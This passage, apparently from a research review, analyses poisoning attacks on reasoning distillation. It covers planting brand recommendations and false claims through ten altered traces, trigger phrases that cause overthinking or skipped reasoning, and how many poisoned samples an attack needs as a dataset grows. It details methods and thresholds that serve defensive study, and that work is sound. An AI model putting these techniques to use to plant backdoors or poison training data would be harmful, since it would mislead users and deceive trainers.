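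The false concept followed a less regular pattern. Its attack success rate fell by 12% as the budget grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which the researchers describe as self-correction. At 4,096 tokens and above, the false reasoning returned. They suggest that extended reasoning can sometimes reinforce a planted error. That is possible, but they offer no evidence for this, such as traces in which the student corrects the error and later returns to it. Users therefore can't rely on longer thinking time to protect against either kind of poison.

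The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the same data. The larger models learned both the poison and the useful reasoning better. In separate experiments on cleaning, the poisoned students with 3 and 14 billion parameters started with attack success rates of 60% and 81%. The two smallest models scored lower on the standard tests after training than before, so a developer who tested them would have little reason to keep them, whether or not the data contained poison. Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that distillation can make small students worse at mathematics.

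The larger models are therefore more concerning, because they both gained from the training and learned more of the planted behavior. But 14 billion parameters is small compared with the biggest models, and the trend is based on four models from one family. Larger models may also know more about a subject, which could make false claims harder to plant.

### What "unseen" means

Chaudhari and colleagues say that their target tasks are unseen in training. They formally define a task as a set of questions, each with a rule for scoring the reply. A target is unseen if none of the training questions belongs to it. By this definition, online privacy is unseen when all the altered examples ask about chemistry.

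But the student does see text about privacy in the altered traces. A joined trace includes a whole piece of reasoning about a privacy question and restates what the user wanted to know. A merged trace contains less, but the researchers designed the merging to bring in the VPN recommendation at several points. The textbook goal is an especially clear case, because the book does not exist and a student could learn its title and author only from the altered traces. The student associates these names with requests for chemistry reading and repeats them in response to such requests.

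This makes the result much less surprising. The student read ten passages in chemistry examples that connected a VPN brand with privacy, rather than inferring a preference for the brand from chemistry alone. It is still notable that ten passages were enough to change most replies, and that the student applied the recommendation to privacy questions although it had never been trained to answer one this way.

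The traces are still a good place to hide the poison. A trainer who checked only the questions and answers would find no mention of privacy or VPNs. Searching the traces for the brand name would find all the altered examples, but the trainer would have to know which name to search for. A false claim about aromaticity would be harder to find by searching than a brand recommendation, because it needs no unusual name.

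In subliminal learning, a planted behavior transfers through training text that looks unrelated to it. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, another forum post, gives the example of a model that comes to love owls after fine-tuning on harmless text that never mentions them, such as strings of numbers. The mechanism must be different from the one in Thought-Transfer, where the student can learn the association directly from what it reads.

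### What the test scores are compared with

Chaudhari and colleagues report that poisoned students improved on standard tests by 10% to 15%, which they consider dangerous because it gives developers a reason to use the poisoned data. The table shows how the two students they trained to give VPN recommendations or false VPN claims scored on the same three tests that Foerster and colleagues used.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
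|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| Student that recommends the VPN | 88.2% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| Student that makes false VPN claims | 88.2% | 45.5% | 33.3% |

The student with the false claims gained only 6.1 percentage points on GPQA, which is below the reported range. The more important problem is that the gains are measured against the model before training. Both students trained on about 990 ordinary reasoning examples and the ten altered ones, and the ordinary examples are an obvious source of the gains. Measuring the poison's effect requires comparing these students with one trained on the clean dataset.

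The researchers did train such a student for their experiment on poisoning rates, but they show its test scores only in a chart and describe the poison's effect on them as marginal. This suggests that reasoning data improves the student and that a little poison doesn't undo the improvement. Developers who compare the student only with the model they started from are still at risk, because they will see a large gain and no sign of trouble. If they also trained a student on clean data, they would probably see little or no advantage in the poisoned student.

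Foerster and colleagues compare the original model, a student trained on clean s1K and nine poisoned students, although they use a different attack and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On MATH, the original model scored 84.0%, the clean student 89.0% and the poisoned students between 87.2% and 90.8%, with an average slightly below the clean student's. On GPQA, the original model scored 49.0%, the clean student 54.0% and the poisoned students between 54.5% and 59.1%. The poisoned students gained about 7 points on average, compared with the clean student's 5, a difference of about five of the test's 198 questions. On AIME, every poisoned student solved fewer of the 30 problems than the clean student, and one solved fewer than the original model, which solved 8.

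AIME scores are too noisy for small differences to mean much. In Thought-Transfer, the student's gain from 20.0% to 33.3% came from solving ten problems instead of six. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports a score of 12.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same test, with a margin of 3.2 percentage points either way, or about one problem. Another indication of the noise is that the two VPN students' GPQA scores differed by 5.5 points, although their training data differed only in the content of ten traces. With this much variation, comparing one clean student with one poisoned student could not show whether the poison slightly raises or lowers scores.

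A clean student is also the right comparison for the attack success rates, because training on harmless data can change how often a model shows a behavior. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a Llama model never claimed to be smarter than other models or people before it was fine-tuned. It did so in 10% of cases after fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples, and in 100% after fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Training on harmless data could also affect the VPN result, since a student that has learned to write longer replies may name more real products. Chaudhari and colleagues report a 0% rate for clean data in their poisoning-rate experiment, which suggests that the effect is small at most, but they do not give a separate clean-data rate for each of the five goals.

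## Can poisoned traces teach a student to waste computation?

In experiments, students trained on traces padded with unnecessary reasoning learned to write far more reasoning than a question needs, which researchers call overthinking. The attacker keeps the answers correct, and a few dozen padded traces can be enough to cause this. It is less clear whether a student also learns to overthink from the ordinary outputs of a teacher that overthinks, because distilled students can write longer traces than their teachers do.

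### Who pays for a long trace

A trace ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much computation. If a padded trace still reaches the right answer, a trainer's usual check won't catch it, and neither will a user who reads only the final answer. The user may blame a slow reply on a busy server.

Customers who pay by the token pay for the trace as well as the answer. If the price is flat or the service is free, the operator bears the cost of a longer trace, which occupies its processors for more time and makes other users wait. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker publishes a compromised model, a developer builds a service on it, and the attacker then sends that service requests containing the trigger. This would hurt a free service, but on one that charges by the token, the attacker would be paying for the attack. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues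 (2026) describe a way around this, in which a popular plug-in's templates insert the trigger phrase into other people's requests.

The total damage also depends on how many requests contain the trigger. *FragToken* (2026), a study of attacks on the cost of running models, notes that ordinary requests dilute the extra cost when they make up most of the traffic. If one request in 100 contains the trigger and its trace is ten times as long as usual, total computation rises by only 9%.

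The first poisoning attacks meant to waste computation used cruder methods. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long, repetitive reply. Before the attack, the model wrote about 490 tokens when a user asked it to repeat something many times. Afterwards it wrote 16,384, the maximum, while its replies to ordinary requests kept their length and quality. The training cost less than a dollar. The team had noticed that a model's replies rarely grow longer than the longest examples in its fine-tuning data, so a single long example was enough to raise the limit.

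In a second version, the attacker also controls the training and can attach the behavior to a trigger phrase. Either way, the model produces endless text that any reader would recognize as a fault. Padding a reasoning trace hides the waste better, because the reply still ends and contains an answer.

### Padding that grows with the trigger

The trigger in BadReasoner is a word that the attacker can repeat, and the number of repetitions sets the amount of unnecessary reasoning. Yi and colleagues had a stronger DeepSeek model add one or two unneeded steps to correct solutions, such as rechecking a calculation or solving the problem another way, while keeping the final answers the same. The training dataset has 100 traces with one extra step, 100 with two and 100 unaltered ones, so the poisoning rate is two thirds.

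The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune five reasoning models, including three of DeepSeek's distilled students, on this dataset. They also trained a comparison copy of each model on the 300 original examples. This is another small case of reasoning distillation. The attacker here trains the model and then publishes it, but the training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so someone who could only publish a dataset could try the same attack.

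The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on 100 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics set.

| Repetitions of the trigger | Tokens, clean copy | Tokens, poisoned copy | Correct, clean copy | Correct, poisoned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 135 | 64% | 66% |
| 1 | 129 | 315 | 59% | 76% |
| 2 | 130 | 458 | 61% | 80% |

Without the trigger, a million queries to the poisoned model would take 135 million tokens. With two repetitions of the trigger in every query, they would take 458 million. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the bill would rise from $270 to $916. One repetition in every query would add 180 million tokens, or $360. If only one query in 100 contained the trigger, two repetitions would add about $6.50 to the total bill.

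This comparison makes the attack look stronger than it is, because 135 tokens is very short for a reasoning model's trace. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1,957 tokens for the same student without this fine-tuning. Its questions were more varied, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. Most of the original traces in Yi and colleagues' training data were under 500 tokens long, and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on short solutions suppresses long reasoning, even without an attack. Yi and colleagues' fine-tuning probably shortened the model's traces a great deal, and the trigger then restored part of the lost length.

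The accuracy figures support this reading. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the untouched student solved 92.8% of the problems. The copy that Yi and colleagues trained on clean examples solved 28% to 38%, depending on how often the question contained the trigger word. Their poisoned copy solved 45% without the trigger and 64% with two repetitions, at an average of 859 tokens. A developer who compared this model with the original would probably reject it for its wrong answers before looking at its running costs.

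Some of the extra steps were useful. Yi and colleagues suggest that the added checking improves accuracy, as longer reasoning generally does. The clearest case of waste is the 32-billion-parameter student on GSM8K, whose traces grew from 136 tokens to 417 while its accuracy fell from 86% to 85%.

The experiment is better evidence that a student can learn to control the length of its reasoning precisely from little data. Just 20 poisoned examples for each level of padding, mixed with 100 clean ones, were enough for the student to write more after two repetitions of the trigger than after one. Models trained on one, two and three repetitions wrote still longer traces after four, which they had never seen. An instruction to answer as concisely as possible made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter student still used 386 tokens after two repetitions, compared with 139 without the trigger.

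### A long passage in front of the reasoning

Liu and colleagues used far more padding, and it is unrelated to the question. GPT-4o writes candidate passages that sound like mathematical reasoning but contain no concrete step toward a solution. It scores them for fluency and resemblance to real traces, then improves on the best ones over three rounds. The attacker puts the chosen passage before the original trace and adds a trigger to the question, an instruction in slightly unusual wording that a user might plausibly have written.

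The researchers fine-tuned six models, including four of DeepSeek's students, on 500 examples, of which 150 contained the padding. The main text gives the passage's length as 20,000 or 40,000 words, but the appendix counts characters in one place and tokens in another. Characters seem most likely, because the researchers cut off every training example at 16,384 tokens. The table gives the results for the longer passage. The length ratio compares traces written with the trigger to clean ones.

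| Model | MATH-500, length ratio | MATH-500, change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K, length ratio | GSM8K, change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.6 | −37 | 62.6 | −82 |
| DeepSeek student, 7 billion | 14.9 | −8 | 63.9 | −5 |
| OpenR1, 7 billion | 10.7 | −9 | 51.3 | −27 |
| Light-R1, 7 billion | 16.4 | −23 | 57.4 | −86 |
| DeepSeek student, 14 billion | 17.1 | 0 | 54.8 | 0 |
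| DeepSeek student, 32 billion | 12.1 | −8 | 59.6 | 0 |

Every triggered trace was more than twice as long as the clean one, which was the researchers' threshold for success. But their claim that the attack preserves the answers holds only for the larger models. Light-R1 and the smallest DeepSeek student almost certainly lost most of their accuracy on school problems. Their reported changes are negative, which would mean improvement by the formula in the appendix, but a gain of 86 points would require the clean model to fail nearly every school problem.

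The accuracy figures are also very noisy. Liu and colleagues tested only 15 inputs for each model and dataset, so a single input changes the accuracy by almost seven points. They removed outliers and degenerate traces from the results as well.

They estimate that a clean reply of about 300 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model takes 5 to 10 seconds and 0.005 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while a triggered reply of about 10,000 tokens takes 3 to 5 minutes and 0.13 kilowatt-hours. A million triggered queries would therefore add 9.7 billion tokens, or $19,400 at the price assumed above, and about 125,000 kilowatt-hours. A server that handles many requests at once would probably use less energy per request.

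The clean replies are short here too. Zhu and colleagues measured replies of 1,820 tokens from an untouched copy of this student, and a triggered reply would be about five times that length, not 33 times. Liu and colleagues also found a ratio of about five on AIME, whose problems need long solutions. They attribute the higher ratio on GSM8K to questions that invite more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the student recites a passage of roughly fixed length whatever the question, so the ratio is highest when the real solution is short.

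The passage is probably easy to learn because it has far more tokens than the real solution and so dominates the training loss. Cutting the poisoned examples from 150 to 50 did not lower the success rate in the two models on which the researchers tested this.

As a baseline, they also padded traces by repeating the original reasoning several times. In the 7-billion-parameter student, six repetitions made the triggered traces on GSM8K about 8 times as long, while nine made them 141 times as long. This jump suggests that the student had stopped finishing its traces, much like the models of Gao and colleagues. A classifier using six features, such as word variety and sentence length, told these repetitive traces from clean ones 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the fluent passage (guessing would give 50%). But the features don't include trace length, which a filter would check first.

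### Teaching a model to skip its reasoning

BoT instead teaches models to skip their reasoning when a question contains a trigger. Zhu and colleagues trained reasoning models on 200 examples that pair a triggered question with a correct answer and no trace, along with 200 ordinary examples that include full traces. When the trigger appeared, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student left out its reasoning in 97.7% of cases and wrote 18 tokens on average, compared with 1,487 without the trigger. Before this training, asking the student to answer without thinking never worked.

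This attack makes the student compute less and give more wrong answers. The trigger lowered the student's accuracy from 93.0% to 25.0% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 16.7% on AIME 2024. When the researchers sorted mathematics problems by difficulty, accuracy fell by 3.2% on the easiest and 82.7% on the hardest, as one would expect if easy problems need little working. This is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 94.0% to 15.2%.

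Preference optimization worked slightly better than supervised fine-tuning. After training on pairs that marked the direct answer as better whenever the trigger was present, the same student skipped its trace every time. In a distillation corpus, however, the poisoned examples would be easy to spot because they have no trace.

### Does overthinking pass from teacher to student?

BadReasoner and BadThink both put the padded traces in the student's training data, with the trigger in the question, so they support the claim that someone who edits a corpus can teach a student to waste computation. The datasets had at most 500 examples, and at least 10% were poisoned. Neither team tested a few padded traces hidden in a corpus the size of DeepSeek's, or padding without any trigger. An attacker might prefer to leave the trigger out, because the student would then overthink on every request.

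A corpus can contain overlong traces without being poisoned, because many teachers overthink. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), a student can partly inherit this inefficiency by learning to reproduce long and unnecessary traces. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a similar effect when Mistral's developers tried to get longer reasoning out of a chat model. Increasing the share of long traces in the fine-tuning data raised scores on science and mathematics tests, but it also led to excessive reflection, internal monologues and backtracking, which the developers considered unnatural in a chat model.

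Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, examined what students learn about when to think longer. The first Chinese idiom in the title refers to a man who copies how the people of Handan walk and forgets his own walk, and the second to a student who surpasses the teacher. They compared R1, its six distilled students and the six related models without reasoning distillation on six kinds of reasoning task, from arithmetic to everyday judgments about causes. People had already solved the same problems, so the researchers could check whether a model's trace was longer on the problems that took people longer.

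They measured this with the correlation $r$ between the logarithm of trace length and the logarithm of human reaction time, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the models without distillation and 0.34 for the students. The students used about as many tokens as R1 overall but distributed them differently across problems. Distillation made their traces longer and made them worse at matching length to difficulty. It also raised their average accuracy to 90.0%, compared with 85.7% for the undistilled models, so the extra tokens were not entirely wasted.

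Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training method. Reinforcement learning rewarded R1 for reaching correct answers, which preserved long traces where they helped. Supervised fine-tuning treats decisive steps and filler alike, so it gives the student no signal about when to stop.

They also argue that students lengthen their original outputs by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem. This can't be true of individual problems. If $C_i$ is the length of a model's output on problem $i$ before distillation, then

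$$\log(2.44\,C_i) = \log C_i + \log 2.44,$$

and adding the same constant to every value does not change a correlation. With a truly fixed factor, the students would match human reaction times exactly as well as the undistilled models did. The factor comes from a regression on each model's average length divided by its accuracy, so it may describe averages reasonably well while hiding large differences between problems.

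Even the clear finding, that students match effort to difficulty less well, may not come from copying the teacher. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself, and counted a response as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. On AIME problems, when the software always chose the most probable next token, a student with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Copying alone would not make the student loop so much more often than its teacher.

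The researchers blame errors in learning, and a short calculation shows how these can produce loops. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and an easy but useless one, such as restating a known fact, with probability $p$. The correct step differs from context to context, and there are $n$ equally common kinds of context that the student cannot tell apart. Training then pushes the student toward the overall frequencies of the steps:

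$$\pi(\text{useless step}) = p, \qquad \pi(\text{each correct step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the teacher gives the correct step a 70% probability and the useless one 30%. The student gives each of the five correct steps 14% and the useless one 30%. If the software picks the most probable option, the student restates the fact. Because this brings it no closer to a solution, it is likely to do so again. When Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher one of the student's stuck traces, the teacher continued the solution without looping.

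Adding randomness to the choice of tokens removes most loops, but the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's. Hu and colleagues ran their models without this randomness and do not report how often the students looped. Their problems were mostly much easier than AIME, and Pipis and colleagues found fewer loops on easier problems, so looping may explain only a small part of the mismatch.

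To tell inheritance from learning errors, one would need to train identical students on answers to the same questions from two equally accurate teachers, one concise and one long-winded. Any difference in the length of the students' answers would then have to come from the teachers. None of these studies made that comparison. Yi, Liu and their colleagues also did not use their compromised models as teachers, so it is unknown whether a triggered habit of overthinking would pass to a new student. It would probably do so only if the trainer's questions happened to contain the trigger, because the poisoned models' traces looked normal in length without it and triggers rarely pass through a teacher's ordinary outputs.

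## How many poisoned traces are enough in a small curated dataset?

Chaudhari and colleagues planted a brand recommendation with only ten altered traces in a training set of 1,000 examples. Other teams tested attacks that alter traces in sets of about that size or smaller. Some developers train on that little data, but others use a hundred thousand examples or more, where ten traces might not be enough. Experiments with other kinds of poison suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data, but no published experiment appears to have tested this with reasoning traces.

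### Who builds these datasets

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues describe in *s1* (2025) how they built s1K. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, just over half from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. Google's Gemini wrote a trace and an answer for each question. The team removed examples with formatting faults and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favoring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples covering 50 subjects. Of these, 384 skipped the later filters because they came from sources the team considered high quality. A week after the release, the team replaced Gemini's traces with traces from DeepSeek's R1 and published the result as s1K-1.1.

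Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong answers in the dataset because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. An automated grader judged 53.6% of the answers in s1K correct, and 63.0% in s1K-1.1. The usual answer check would therefore remove nearly half of s1K, and the published recipe omits it. An attacker who altered a copy of s1K might not need to keep the answers correct.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced tens of millions of mathematics problems to an even smaller set of 817. They dropped the problems that a small mathematics model could solve, then kept only those on which stronger models, including R1, often failed. They started with official solutions where these existed, so a teacher model did not write everything in the set.

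Bespoke-Stratos has about 17,000 examples with traces from R1. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset, OpenThoughts-114k. Marten also generated the R1 traces for s1K-1.1. The same few people, teacher models and problem collections turn up repeatedly in these datasets, so a fault in one source could reach several datasets.

Chaudhari and colleagues list monthly downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

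| Dataset | Examples | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|
| s1K | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 17,000 | 7,000 |
| Medical-O1-SFT | 90,000 | 6,000 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 76,000 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 | 14,000 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 5.7 million | 12,000 |

The table uses the sizes given in the names of OpenThoughts-114k and OpenR1-Math-220k, because the researchers list both datasets at about twice those sizes without explanation. Download counts are a rough guide to use, since many downloads never lead to a trained model and one copy can be used to train many models.

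### Why a small set gives each example so much influence

Small datasets are popular because training on them is cheap and works well. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on s1K in 26 minutes, using about 7 hours of processor time, compared with 394 hours for the full pool of 59,000 examples from which s1K was selected. The model trained on s1K scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, one problem fewer than the 53.3% scored by the model trained on the full pool. A model trained on 1,000 random examples from the pool scored only 36.7%. AIME is a noisy test, but the result gives developers a reason to download s1K instead of selecting their own examples.

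LIMO and s1 give similar explanations for the effect, suggesting that a modern model has already learned to reason during pretraining and that a few good examples only show it how to use that ability. If they are right, a few bad examples could also bring out something the model can already do, such as recommending a product. That would fit the finding in Thought-Transfer that recommendations succeeded more often than false claims, although neither s1 nor LIMO studied poisoning.

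Selecting for long traces may also favor poisoned ones, because attaching foreign reasoning to the end of a trace makes it longer. Muennighoff and colleagues avoided this risk by generating all the traces themselves, but a curator who selects from other people's traces would face it.

Training on a small dataset also usually involves several passes. Chaudhari and colleagues trained for three, so ten poisoned traces accounted for 30 of the 3,000 examples the student saw. When they varied the number of passes, the attack success rate rose sharply at first and leveled off around the third or fourth. Benchmark scores followed a similar pattern, so a trainer who stopped early to avoid the poison would also give up some of the gain in reasoning.

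They also varied the poisoning rate. The attack success rate rose from 0% with clean data to more than 80% with 2% of the data poisoned, which is 20 traces in s1K. The planted textbook recommendation had already reached 79% with 10 traces, so if they used the same goal in this test, doubling the number of poisoned traces added very little. Poisoning hardly affected benchmark scores, so an attacker would have little reason to stay below 2%, except that more altered traces are easier to find.

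### Does the count or the share matter?

An attack's success may depend on either the share or the number of poisoned traces in the dataset. If the share matters, clean examples dilute the poison, and an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned traces in a dataset ten times as large. If the number matters, the attacker needs about as many poisoned traces in a large dataset as in a small one.

The poisoning-rate test can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned traces from that of their share of the dataset. It seems to have used s1K throughout, so going from 10 to 20 poisoned traces doubled both. Foerster and colleagues added increasing amounts of poison to the same 1,000 clean examples, so the number and share also rose together. The code goal in Thought-Transfer used 200 altered traces instead of 10 at the same share, but it also planted a different behavior, so it doesn't isolate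 the effect of the number either.

The best evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. The amount of clean text increased with model size, and the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest.

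Every model learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn, which could hide the effect of diluting the poison in more text. To check this, the two smaller model sizes were also trained on half and on twice the usual amount of text, with similar results.

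Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to reasoning distillation. In one, they trained GPT-3.5 to answer in German when a question contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

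To summarize the GPT-3.5 results, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

$$S(\beta, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where $S$ is the attack success rate as a fraction, $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset. Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\ln (n/2)}{\ln (1/S)}\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)}.$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 35 in 10,000 and 37 in 100,000. If success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, the number would rise from 32 to 3,200. The formula's values are lower than the 50 to 90 examples observed, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the exact number. The researchers also warn that quite different formulas could fit the same data.

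### Ten traces in a set of 114,000

Suppose a developer merges the poisoned s1K into a larger collection, making a shuffled set of 114,000 traces that includes the ten altered ones. Their share falls from 1% to about 0.009%. If the share matters, the attack should fail almost completely, because restoring the 1% share would take 1,140 altered traces. If only the count matters, the student should still recommend the VPN in about 69% of its replies to privacy questions.

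Training updates the model after each batch, a small group of examples. With 32 examples per batch and three passes through the data, training on s1K takes about 94 updates, of which about 26 include a poisoned trace. Training on the merged set takes about 10,700 updates, of which about 30 include a poisoned trace. The number of poisoned updates is similar, but about 350 clean updates now separate one from the next, instead of two or three. The two hypotheses differ on whether those clean updates undo what the model learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack's success depends on the number of updates containing poison, because their attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch.

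Their formula predicts something between the two extremes. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, the logarithm of $S$ is proportional to $\ln(2/n)$, so

$$S_{114{,}000} = S_{1{,}000}^{\;\ln(57{,}000)/\ln(500)} \approx S_{1{,}000}^{\;1.76}.$$

Applied to the success rates that Chaudhari and colleagues measured with ten traces, this gives the following predictions.

| Planted behavior | Measured, 10 in 1,000 | Predicted, 10 in 114,000 |
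|---|---|---|
| Recommending the fictional textbook | 79% | 66% |
| Recommending the VPN | 69% | 52% |
| False claim about aromatic molecules | 43% | 23% |
| False claim about VPNs | 22% | 7% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that the formula applies to reasoning traces. The number of poisoned examples needed for a strong attack hardly grows with the dataset, but an attack that only partly works in a small dataset can still lose much of its effect in a large one.

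The prediction also depends on the data being shuffled. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning, training on the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the success rate to nearly zero. A developer who trained on s1K first and then on the larger collection might get a much cleaner student than one who mixed the two.

### How far the result carries over to traces

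The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely with the planted behavior. *The 'Sure' Trap*, a 2025 study of poisoned fine-tuning data, concludes from earlier work that tens of poisoned samples, often less than 1% of the data, are usually enough. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a much higher threshold in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to take an extra harmful action when a trigger is present, and counted an attack as successful if the agent did so in at least 90% of the test prompts with the trigger.

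| Planted behavior | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a textbook or VPN (Chaudhari and colleagues) | 990 | 10 | 69% to 79% of replies |
| Switching to another mathematics problem (Foerster and colleagues) | 1,000 | about 30 | No effect |
| Switching to another mathematics problem (Foerster and colleagues) | 1,000 | about 60 | 10% of traces, 3% of answers |
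| Answering in German (Souly and colleagues) | about 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90 | More than 80% of replies |
| Extra harmful action (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 795 to 3,181 | fewer than 750 | Never reached the 90% threshold |
| Extra harmful action (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 795 to 3,181 | 1,000 or more | Often reached the 90% threshold |

Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 training runs, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a much weaker test of dilution than that of Souly and colleagues, who varied it a hundredfold. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance.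 Four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended with almost the same training loss, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The share of poisoned examples did matter for keeping the behavior hidden. When they outnumbered the clean ones, the agent often took the harmful action without the trigger too. Among successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 showed the harmful action on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 7 of 27 runs with more poisoned examples than clean ones. Ten poisoned traces in s1K would make up far less than half of the dataset.

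The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and 90 at the lowest. An attacker who publishes a dataset can't know which setting its users will choose. Making several passes over the data probably lowers the number too. The GPT-3.5 runs made only one pass, while the student models of Chaudhari and colleagues trained on each poisoned trace three times.

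A more important difference is what the clean data contains. Souly and colleagues used trigger phrases that never occur in clean text, so no clean example showed the model a different response to them. In their Llama experiment, the examples that directly competed with the poison were refusals of harmful questions without the trigger, and there were always exactly as many of these as poisoned examples. The clean data that grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples was mostly ordinary instructions, which have little to do with the planted behavior. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data hardly weakens the poison's effect, but it did not test a large amount of competing data.

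The VPN attack is triggered by the subject of the question rather than a set phrase, and people often ask about online privacy. s1K has no privacy questions, so nothing in it contradicted the poison. A general collection of 114,000 examples might include a few hundred privacy questions with answers that don't mention the brand, and each would train the student to answer without it. If such examples weaken the attack, the poison's share of the examples on its own subject is what matters, and merging datasets would protect a student on some subjects but not others. Mathematics and code collections of any size would offer little protection against a planted VPN recommendation.

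To find out how dataset size and clean examples affect the poisoning, researchers would have to place the same ten altered traces in shuffled sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 114,000 examples, testing each size with no clean examples on the target subject and again with several hundred. Three passes over the largest set would take over a hundred times as much computation as over s1K, which may be why the published tests use s1K.

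Which datasets deserve the most concern depends on whether the share or the number of poisoned traces matters. If the share matters, small curated sets are the most exposed, because a large collection would dilute the same number of poisoned traces. If the number matters, an attacker would do better to alter ten traces in a large collection, which is harder to review, by hand or with a model, and can be more widely used. OpenThoughts-114k, for example, has 38 times as many monthly downloads as s1K.

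## Does a trigger hidden in a teacher reach students trained on its ordinary outputs?

In the attacks described so far, someone edits the corpus. A teacher can also have a backdoor itself, and a trainer may unknowingly collect that teacher's answers to ordinary questions. In experiments, students trained on the text of such answers did not pick up the backdoor, but students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same answers often picked up part of it, especially when the attacker had built the trigger from common words. Nobody appears to have run these tests on long reasoning traces.

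### How often the trigger would have to occur

Let $q_b(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the backdoored teacher gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q_c(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the teacher before the attack. A perfectly hidden backdoor changes nothing unless the trigger is present, so

$$q_b(y \mid x) = q_c(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ without the trigger.}$$

If a backdoored teacher differs from a clean one only when the trigger appears, and the trainer's prompts never contain the trigger, both teachers produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no student could learn the difference. The backdoor can therefore pass to a student only if some prompts contain the trigger by chance, or if planting the backdoor also slightly changed the teacher's behavior on other prompts.

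The first possibility is easy to estimate. If a trigger makes up a fraction $f$ of all words, the expected number of prompts containing it among $N$ prompts of $L$ words each is about $N L f$. For an odd string that occurs once in ten million words, a corpus as large as DeepSeek's, with 800,000 prompts of perhaps 50 words, would have about 4 such prompts. The expected number in a set of 1,000 prompts is 0.005, so only one such set in 200 would contain the trigger.

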